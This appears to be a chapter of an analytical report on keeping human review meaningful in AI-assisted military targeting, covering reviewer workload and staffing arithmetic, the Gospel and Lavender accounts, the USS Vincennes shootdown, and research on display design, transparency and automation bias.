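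Automation did not reliably make work feel easier either. The average for workload was −0.24, a weak tendency towards less effort, but two experiments found a strong tendency towards more. Some studies of drivers who supervise a partly automated car have also found workload no lower than in manual driving, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to set out to combine the research in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. A plan to cut staff because software is expected to reduce each person's workload therefore needs a trial with the actual system.

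One response to these trade-offs is adaptive automation, which changes the level of automation during use, for instance when the operator is overloaded. Critics object that this makes the system less predictable, and the US Army is still studying what happens when control passes between pilot and machine. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) examined how these handoffs affect workload, situation awareness and trust in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. In targeting, an overload rule could switch a unit from requiring the operator's consent to relying on the operator's veto on its busiest day, when each building gets the least attention. It would be safer to let the software do more of the searching and sorting under pressure and keep the consent rule fixed.

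### The dispute over levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up levels altogether. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, calls studies that define levels of autonomy "counter-productive" because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The board also objected that levels suggest a vehicle can operate at one setting for a whole mission. In practice, a system performs several functions at once, some with a person's approval and some without, and the mix changes as the mission goes on.

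The board proposed that designers examine each system in three ways. They would look at who does what at each rank, from sensor operator to mission commander, track how the division of work changes between phases of a mission, and record what they give up for each gain. An efficient planning system, for example, may make a wrong plan hard to revise. For a targeting system, designers would record how an officer can reconsider what a building is after the software has assigned an aircraft to it.

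*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) raises a different objection, that a single scale wrongly implies people lose control whenever machines do more. It treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets a surgeon cut more precisely. In targeting, software that automatically fetched the three latest photographs of a building, with their dates, would add automation and also make the officer better able to refuse a recommended target.

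Part of the board's objection applies only to giving a whole system a single score. The four-stage model allows a different level of automation for each stage, and an engineer can set the levels again for each phase of a mission. Shneiderman thinks dividing automation into stages does not fix the main fault, which is treating full automation as the goal. However, Parasuraman and his co-authors do not treat it as the goal when they recommend moderate automation for high-risk decisions.

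Researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation predict anything outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. Wickens (2017) replies in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design if it is simplified in some places and made more detailed in others. Wickens helped create the model and co-wrote the 2014 meta-analysis that is the best evidence for it. The meta-analysis shows that the degree of automation can predict the direction of some effects, mostly in simulations with students. A high level of automation is therefore a reason to test for particular failures,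 but not a basis for estimating how often a targeting unit will make them.

### The case for high automation

Doing targeting tasks manually has its own risks. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them, when it was climbing. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so controllers had to work it out by comparing readings during the fight. A computer calculates this rate faster and more reliably than a person does.

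Although the Defense Science Board criticized the use of levels, it thought that American forces used too little automation. It pointed to proven functions such as automatic landing and route planning, and blamed operators' distrust on poor design and rushed deployment. In its later study on autonomy, the Board concluded that autonomy can improve the speed and quality of decisions when time is short, but warned of possible dangers.

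Automation can also stop people from making mistakes. Shneiderman gives the example of jet engines whose reverse thrust will not engage until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. A targeting system could similarly block strikes on any site on the no-strike list until a senior officer had reviewed them. An out-of-date entry might temporarily protect a real launcher, but the officer could correct that error, whereas nobody can undo a strike on a hospital. This is a reason to automate refusals further than approvals.

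Missile defence is the clearest case for letting a machine act without consent. Suppose 12 missiles are approaching, a crew has 40 seconds to launch interceptors, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each launch. The officer can approve only four launches, so the other eight missiles get through. Shneiderman groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers as devices that must act before a person can intervene and therefore need extremely careful design and extensive testing.

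Cummings writes that full automation often works best for tasks that need no flexibility and where the system is unlikely to fail. She advises against high levels of automation in changing situations, where software cannot take account of everything relevant. Targeting a ballistic missile on a predictable path comes close to meeting the conditions for full automation. Aircraft are harder to classify, and Patriot crews with ten seconds to veto the computer's solution shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. A repair workshop does not meet the conditions because its use can change. It will usually still be there in an hour, so an operator has time to check it.

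When a machine must fire without an operator's consent, people make their decisions earlier. They choose when to switch the system to automatic, which area it covers, what speed and height identify an object as a missile, and when the system must switch back. These settings determine every launch that follows, so they need the same scrutiny an officer would otherwise give each target.

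## Giving reviewers enough time to decide

A designer can work out before a system enters service whether reviewers will have time to check its output. An officer who has an hour to check one repair workshop can ring the analyst who wrote the entry and wait for an answer, but with 40 buildings to check in that hour, the officer has a minute and a half for each.

### Utilisation and fan-out

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time on duty spent actively working on tasks. An officer who spends 42 minutes of each hour reviewing targets has a utilisation of 70 percent. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse.

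Spare time also absorbs bursts of work. Suppose nominations reach a single reviewer at random, and the time each one takes varies widely around an average of t. For one common pattern of variation, queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a target as

wait = t·u/(1 − u)

where u is utilisation. With 30-minute reviews, the wait is 70 minutes at 70 percent utilisation and four and a half hours at 90 percent. Reviewers who share one queue get to each target much sooner, but their queue also lengthens steeply as utilisation approaches 100 percent.

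Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise. Researchers first calculated it for ground robots from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). NT is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is how long a person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the fan-out is six, because the operator can help five other robots during those ten minutes. But that operator is always busy. Limiting the operator's utilisation to 70 percent reduces the number of robots from six to four.

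The formula also leaves out waiting. Two robots may need help at once, or one may be stuck without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell add these delays as wait time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits an average of three minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from six to three.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator in the four-drone simulation that Mitchell and colleagues had used to compare aids for the operator. Twelve people took part, three with each aid, in half-hour sessions with either seven or 13 events that forced a change of plan. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits that occurred because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, and they made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones one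 operator could control in the busier sessions by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the aid. The smallest drop came under management by exception, which gave the operator 30 seconds for each veto. These percentages are rough because only three people used each aid, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them elsewhere.

The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, so an idle operator can still be failing. Low utilisation is therefore poor evidence of good review. An officer who approves each target at a glance will also have plenty of spare time.

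Capacity also depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a 2016 study, found that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones, but the operator only had to monitor their condition. The researchers needed a second study to find out how many drones an operator could manage while also running the drones' missions and sensors.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

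Older Tomahawk cruise missiles followed the course set at launch. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk can be given a new target in flight, so an operator has to watch the missiles and redirect them. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes experiments in which 42 Navy participants did this job in a simulator. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a bar for each missile's time of impact and remaining fuel. The other showed a chat window and a table of the missiles that could still change target.

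When an urgent order came in, the participant chose a missile to redirect. Both in quiet periods and while a missile needed redirecting, a simulated superior sent questions such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30. Response time indicated how much attention the participant had to spare. Cummings found that workload rose and performance got worse as the scenarios became more complex and the number of missiles increased. In the full results, which she published with Stephanie Guerlain in 2007, participants had 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and performance fell significantly at 16.

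Estimates of how many missiles one person can handle may not hold for other people or other screens. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 university students on three numbers of missiles, with and without the matrix. The matrix helped, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how many missiles a person could handle. A targeting unit should therefore measure capacity with its own staff and software.

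Cummings also found that many participants answered all their messages before turning to an urgent missile, even though she had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and answering messages came last. People who were still answering ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to have lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.29). Cummings treats this analysis as exploratory, and it cannot show that the chat caused the lower scores, but it suggests that a staffing plan should allow time for messages and phone calls as well as reviews.

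### A thousand nominations in a day

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours and one person reviews each for 30 minutes. That is 500 person-hours of work, which 21 reviewers could finish in a day only if they worked nonstop. If reviewers spend 70 percent of their shifts reviewing targets, the unit needs 30 on duty at any time, or 60 people on 12-hour shifts. If a lawyer also spends half an hour on each target, it needs 60 lawyers as well. At 20 seconds a target, one person could finish the list in under six hours.

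In half an hour, a reviewer can open the target folder, check the date of the newest photograph, compare it with earlier ones, search the no-strike list and call the analyst. If the building has become a clinic, one of those steps may reveal it, for example if a photograph shows ambulances at the door. If nobody has photographed the site since the clinic opened, the reviewer may miss the change, but can still see that the evidence is old and ask for a new photograph.

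In 20 seconds, the reviewer can read the label and the confidence score, glance at one image and confirm that the marker sits on a building. That is enough to catch a mistyped coordinate. But the reviewer would probably still approve the clinic as a target, because its roof looks the same as it did when mechanics worked there.

It is also optimistic to assume that nominations arrive evenly. If 200 arrive in the first hour, 30 reviewers who together clear 60 an hour without a break will need more than three hours to review them. The unit can hold nominations back, call in more people or shorten the reviews. Shortening reviews is easiest because each reviewer can read a little less without anyone authorising it. A unit that wants to avoid this has to decide beforehand that surplus nominations will wait.

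### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days.

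If each target takes half an hour to review and reviewers spend 70 percent of their shift reviewing, the first day's pace requires 30 reviewers on duty at once. The campaign's average of about 340 targets a day requires 11. The American armed forces could easily find that many people, so the pace alone does not prove that review was hasty.

The totals are not evidence of careful review either. They count only strikes, leaving out the nominations that reviewers spent time on and rejected. They also don't show when the reviews took place. Analysts prepare many targets long before a war, and they may have spent days on a building that aircraft hit on the first night. For those targets, how recently somebody had checked the folder matters more.

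The fan-out formula for robots can also estimate how many folders one analyst can keep current. A folder's neglect time is how long it can go unchecked before its evidence is too old to trust. If that is 60 eight-hour working days and a recheck takes two hours, the fan-out is 480/2 + 1, or 241 folders per analyst, which falls to about 168 at 70 percent utilisation. Keeping 13,000 folders current would then take 78 analysts who did nothing else. With 20 analysts, each folder would be rechecked about once every 230 working days, or most of a year.

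A missile launcher that appears during the war has no target folder prepared in advance, so reviewers have to finish the whole review before it moves. Counting such targets separately from prepared ones, with the minutes of review for each, would be far more informative than a total.

The same arithmetic applies to the Army's comparison of 20 people using Maven with an Iraq-war team of 2,000, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also cites. Split into two shifts, 20 people at 70 percent utilisation provide 168 person-hours a day. That allows almost half an hour for each of 340 targets, or ten minutes for each of 1,000, if the team does nothing but review. A team of this size can therefore have enough time for careful work on an average day of such a campaign but too little on the first day.

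### Review times for Gospel and Lavender

Reporting on Israel's systems in Gaza describes review in more detail. The Washington Institute describes Gospel and Lavender as systems that combine intelligence and recommend targets. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender reportedly marks individuals as suspected militants.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the military had previously produced about 50 a year. With three reviewers on duty around the clock, each of 100 daily targets could get a half-hour review. But a former intelligence officer told the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call in 2023 that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and believed their superiors judged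 them by how many targets they generated. If that account is right, adding reviewers would have produced more targets without making the reviews longer.

In April 2024 the same two outlets published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the investigation reported that the main check was whether the person was a man. It also reported that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Checking for men would remove women marked by mistake, but it would not catch a man marked because he shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

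The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. It has also said that Gospel makes recommendations, which a human analyst compares with their own identification.

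Records could largely settle the conflict between these accounts. A log of when each officer opened and approved a target, and how many targets they refused, would show whether reviews took seconds or hours. Without one, outsiders have to weigh anonymous testimony against an official denial. The 20-second figure is what one officer reported, and it may not describe every unit or every month of the war.

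### Whether speed frees people to think

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran campaign that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. Supporters of these systems often add that this speed leaves people more time for judgement.

Part of the case is sound. Joseph Votel, a retired general who held the same command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. Software that finds the newest photograph in seconds leaves the reviewer more time to study it. For some tasks, such as warning a crew flying towards a missile battery, there is no reason to keep any of the delay. The Washington Institute cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who credits AI with cutting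 the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

When software helps prepare targets for strikes, the benefit depends on how the commander uses the hours saved. Suppose ten analysts are working at all times, and each target takes one analyst five and a half hours to prepare by hand and half an hour to review. They complete 40 targets a day. Software then cuts the preparation to six minutes. If the commander still wants 40 targets a day, each can have almost six hours of review. If the commander keeps reviews at half an hour, the analysts can complete 400. If the commander wants 1,000, about eight minutes remain for each review.

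Critics raised the danger of that last choice with Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses thought human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Cooper's assurance does not answer this concern, because a person can make the final decision on every target without having time to establish what it is. The witnesses described a risk, and only records of how long reviewers spent could show how often it occurred in Iran, where the campaign included a deadly strike on a school in Minab.

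### A minimum time to decide

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a June 2026 letter to the committees that draft the annual defence bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the phrase has no definition and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). One response is a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). However, an officer with full authority over a target can still have only 20 seconds to decide.

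In a separate paper, ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that extra time then helps less and less.

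Those figures rest partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the traffic around them. The diminishing returns after seven seconds do not carry over to reviewing a target, because a driver can see most of the relevant facts through the windscreen, whereas an officer who wonders whether a workshop has become a clinic needs facts that may not be on the screen. The most useful information may come twenty minutes into the review, when an analyst answers the phone.

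ARI proposes its five-second minimum for autonomous weapons, not for reviewing nominations, where it would be a very weak standard. The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets took four times as long, and one person giving each target five seconds could approve 1,000 in under an hour and a half. Even for autonomous weapons, the minimum is hard to reconcile with ARI's own evidence. ARI argues that Patriot missile crews with ten seconds or less, up to twice the proposed minimum, could not take in a recommendation and override it. It acknowledges that five seconds is at the lower end of what makes judgement possible, and that operators also need training, suitable displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

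Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. After the first, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. An officer then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at the second aircraft. A longer countdown might not have helped, because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do.

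A compulsory wait has a further weakness for target review, since people can sit through it while doing something else. It would be better to specify the checks a reviewer must make, time them in trials with the unit's own staff, and limit the number of nominations accordingly:

targets per day = reviewers on duty × 24 × 0.7 / hours per review

Twelve reviewers who each need half an hour per target can review about 400 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 would have to find more reviewers or leave some targets for later.

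Giving reviewers more time can be dangerous when the target is a launcher, because it may fire before they decide, and people may die as a result. In that case, a commander could allow a shorter review and record the reason. Reviewers can usually take until the next day to decide on a fixed building.

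## Designing the display the operator decides from

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately from take-off to impact and kept a record, so investigators could compare the aircraft's real path with what the crew believed about it.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

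The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), puts the time from first detection to impact at just over seven minutes. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. Under standing instructions, an operator entered the new radar contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked it against the airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

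The supervisor then asked the aircraft to identify itself. Aircraft answer such requests with coded radio signals, and the airliner sent a code in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The supervisor saw a second code, in the military Mode II, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. When an operator selected an aircraft on this equipment, the zone from which it accepted replies stayed in place until the operator moved it by hand. The supervisor kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. By then it had flown several miles towards the ship, but the zone was still at the airport.

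The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the contact on the large screen. The label did not show that the identification rested on one brief signal. An officer later stood up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

The contact's number had also changed. The Vincennes first numbered it 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, numbered it 4131. The ships' data link merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes selected that number for five seconds. Fogarty found that the link never gave two aircraft the same number at once, which rules out a computer mix-up, but somebody could still have asked about the airliner by its old number.

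The most serious disagreement was about altitude. Reports to Captain Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed radar data around the control room, began reporting that it was descending. About 20 seconds later, Rogers turned the firing key.

| | What crew members reported or remembered | What the system recorded |
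|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Military code linked to the F-14 | Only the Mode III code, throughout |
| Altitude shortly before launch | Falling; several remembered about 7,800 feet | Rising, through 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

On the Sides, which was not fighting the gunboats, two operators judged the contact to be an airliner, and the captain decided it was no threat to the ship. The captain's judgement was easier to make because the aircraft was not flying directly at the Sides.

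### The display or the crew

Rogers followed the battle on large flat screens that showed each contact's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console. Cummings attributes the accident to an inadequate and overly complex display and, citing a secondary source, says the investigation found this. But in the inquiry itself, Fogarty rated the performance of Aegis as excellent and thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once the coordinator believed that the contact was an F-14, he appears to have made the evidence fit an attack, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". When early findings leaked, Time's *blaming men not machines* reported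 them as blaming the operators.

Yet the same inquiry recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screen and making the listening zone follow the selected aircraft. In his endorsement, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted the Navy to look at showing whether a contact was ascending or descending. He asked for more "human engineering" of the displays so that a captain could pick out the crucial facts.

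The recorded heights imply a climb of roughly 30 feet a second, so someone who glanced at the read-out once would have seen about 12,000 feet but not whether the altitude was rising or falling. Detecting the climb meant comparing readings while the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, overstated the case when he wrote that a quick look at the read-out would have shown the altitude increasing.

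But the missing altitude trend does not explain why people reported 7,800 feet when the read-out showed over 12,000, an error they could have caught by glancing at it. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. This is plausible because the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, so a countdown of "twelve, eleven, ten" in miles would have sounded like a descent in thousands of feet. The coordinator later remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away.

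The inquiry therefore supports part of each explanation. Aegis measured the aircraft correctly, but its displays made it hard to see that the aircraft was climbing and showed doubtful and firm identifications in the same way. The captain's air-warfare adviser also repeated the report of a descent without checking the read-out directly in front of him.

A better display may not have saved the aircraft. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the contact came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and did not respond to warnings. He added that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated an unidentified contact as hostile. A display that corrects a false belief about altitude cannot change a rule that treats unidentified contacts as hostile by default.

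Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist had issued an administrative censure to one officer, but Crowe advised against it and Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, had it withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

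### The Navy's new displays

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives a second reason for the programme. In 1987 the captain of USS Stark held fire against an approaching aircraft that he believed harmless, and it attacked the ship and killed members of the crew. A display that only made captains slower to fire would have addressed just one of these two errors.

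The researchers first watched experienced officers work with existing equipment in simulated coastal operations. The officers made many of the mistakes that had occurred on the Vincennes. They mixed up contact numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, attached events to the wrong contact and kept to their first judgement after new information contradicted it.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a display designed to address these failures. An arrow shows whether a contact is climbing, level or descending. A side view plots the contact's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its path whenever the officer selects it. The same view shows the range of each side's weapons. A timeline lists the actions that the ship's orders call for and marks those already taken. Another panel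 gives the evidence for and against the current assessment of the contact, and the assumptions an officer must accept to believe it.

Eight teams of expert naval officers tested an earlier version, which lacked the built-in map. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. The scenarios had many contacts, several of them ambiguous. At set moments the experimenters asked the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons, which contacts mattered most. They compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

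With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. By the last check there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the new display were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They needed fewer messages to exchange basic data, and fewer of their clarifying questions concerned a contact's speed or altitude.

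These results support the display as a whole, but Morrison and colleagues did not test its parts separately, so the trend arrow's contribution is unknown. Their main measures also concerned recognising and answering threats. The claim that the display would help officers avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft rested on the officers' ratings. The study did not count wrongful engagements, which is a large omission for a programme that began with the Vincennes.

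The last planned TADMUS experiment would have left the display's own effect uncertain too. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a plan to compare eight six-person teams on standard equipment with eight that had both the new display and extra training, so any advantage could have come from either. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but the researchers ran them mainly to refine the procedure.

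### Conclusions, data and trends

The TADMUS designers decided that the display should not filter or extensively process data and should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. The altitude arrow, for example, does a calculation that people do badly, but the officer still has to decide what a climb implies. By contrast, the output "F-14" replaces the signals with an answer. The simulated battle described earlier gives the designers experimental support, because wrong recommendations hurt accuracy and a plain list of facts did not.

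A reviewer with 40 buildings to check cannot start from raw signals each time, so a targeting display has to show some conclusions, but it can also show the evidence for each one. The label "repair workshop" might appear with "two vehicles photographed in March; no later image", so the reviewer can see that it depends on one observation. The crew of the Vincennes could not see this from the tag on their screen.

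Trends matter most when a single reading fits several explanations. Hutchins and colleagues note that officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat. Between those heights, they need other evidence. Flight 655 was in this middle band when the missiles hit it, so whether it was climbing or descending mattered more than its altitude. For a building, the display can show the trend as a row of dated photographs. If lorries disappear from the yard and ambulances start to arrive, the change is much easier to see across four pictures than in the latest one alone.

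### Evidence against, and reasons for

An operator who already believes a contact is hostile needs to see the evidence against that belief. The TADMUS panel of evidence for and against was meant to show it, and officers rated the panel a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time. But they looked more often at displays they could read at a glance. An officer in a hurry may never open a panel of contrary evidence, so the strongest contrary fact should appear beside the recommendation.

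Software can also explain its recommendations. Jessie Chen, a US Army research psychologist, and colleagues divide this transparency into three levels: what the software proposes, why it proposes it, and what outcome it predicts, including how uncertain it is. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software offered a preferred plan and a second choice. In each set of eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong three times because of outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

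People performed better as the software showed more of its reasoning and expectations. They also trusted it more, and their workload and response time did not increase. This is the best result for transparency in a military task, but the setting was favourable because participants had information that could reveal the software's error and were choosing between two plans. An officer looking at a misidentified clinic may have no such information and may need to reject every option on the screen.

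Other experiments found that explanations can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The people and the AI were about equally accurate alone. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

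The two experiments are compatible, because an explanation helps an operator who can compare it with something else they know. If the software's stated reason for choosing a route is that the road is clear, and the operator has just read that the road is mined, the operator can spot the mistake. If the operator knows nothing about the road, the same explanation only makes the advice sound better founded. A targeting display should therefore link each reason to the photograph, intercept or report behind it, and buyers should test explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

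### The age and source of the evidence

Morrison and colleagues had their display show each alert's age, because officers wanted to know it and existing systems gave only the time the alert occurred. Working out the age is easy, but an officer with a dozen contacts has to do it repeatedly. A target folder can carry several dates that mean different things. An analyst may have edited the entry yesterday, using a photograph from last month, to repeat a judgement about the building that somebody made two years ago. A display that shows only "updated yesterday" would mislead the reviewer.

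Showing people the date of a report does not always make them more careful. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy while software recommended route changes. People were less inclined to accept the advice uncritically when the software gave its reasons, but more inclined to again when it also showed how old the underlying report was. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of the extra information, since participants could not easily tell what a report's age implied for the route.

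Designers can remove some of that ambiguity by stating what a date means for the decision. If the display shows "No image within the unit's six-month limit; request a new one" instead of "Image: 14 months old", the officer doesn't have to work out whether the age is a problem or what to do about it. A stricter design withholds the approve button until somebody has renewed the evidence or a named officer has accepted its age, because people can learn to dismiss a warning that appears on half of their targets.

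If three reports about a building all come from one informant, the display should count them as one source, because repeated reports of one observation can feel like separate confirmations. On the Vincennes, many people in the control room heard "F-14" on the internal circuits, and several believed that the ship's signals-intelligence team had reported it too. The member of that team who testified denied doing so.

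### Uncertainty

A confidence score is useful only if the reader knows what it measures. Suppose software identifies the vehicles in a photograph as missile launchers with 90 percent confidence, and analysts estimate a 70 percent chance that the building beside them is still a workshop. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. If the screen shows only "90 percent" next to the building, the officer may not realize that the number refers only to the identification of the vehicles.

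A system's confidence also varies from case to case, which an average doesn't show. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, studied 30 pilots in a flight simulator, where an imperfect aid advised them on how to respond when ice built up on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its confidence in its current judgement, continually updated. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed an action that the aid had wrongly recommended.

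That benefit depended on the aid's confidence falling when it was likely to be wrong. Software that has learned to recognise workshops from their roofs may label a clinic with the same roof a workshop, with high confidence. Before displaying a confidence score, a buyer needs to check it against sites whose use is already known. About nine in ten of the sites that the software scored at 90 percent should be correctly labelled. The sites used for the check must be like those in the coming campaign, since a score that was accurate in a desert may be inaccurate in a city.

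### Alternatives, and committing to a view first

A display can offer alternative ways to strike a target or alternative identifications of it. A list of three aircraft that could strike a workshop lets the officer choose how to strike, but doesn't prompt the officer to question whether the building is a workshop. The TADMUS panel let an officer consider a contact as a threat, a non-threat or an unknown, and see how the data fitted each. A targeting display could do the same with "workshop", "clinic" and "not enough evidence to say". The third option matters because it gives an undecided officer something to choose other than approval. Given the results of the battle simulation, the display probably needs to list the alternatives without putting the machine's recommendation first.

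A stronger measure is to hide the recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose how to reduce the carbohydrates. One design made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, and the most protective designs were the least liked. A unit that chose its software by operators' preferences might well reject the safer display.

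Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback, because it makes people more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional finding before they saw the advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

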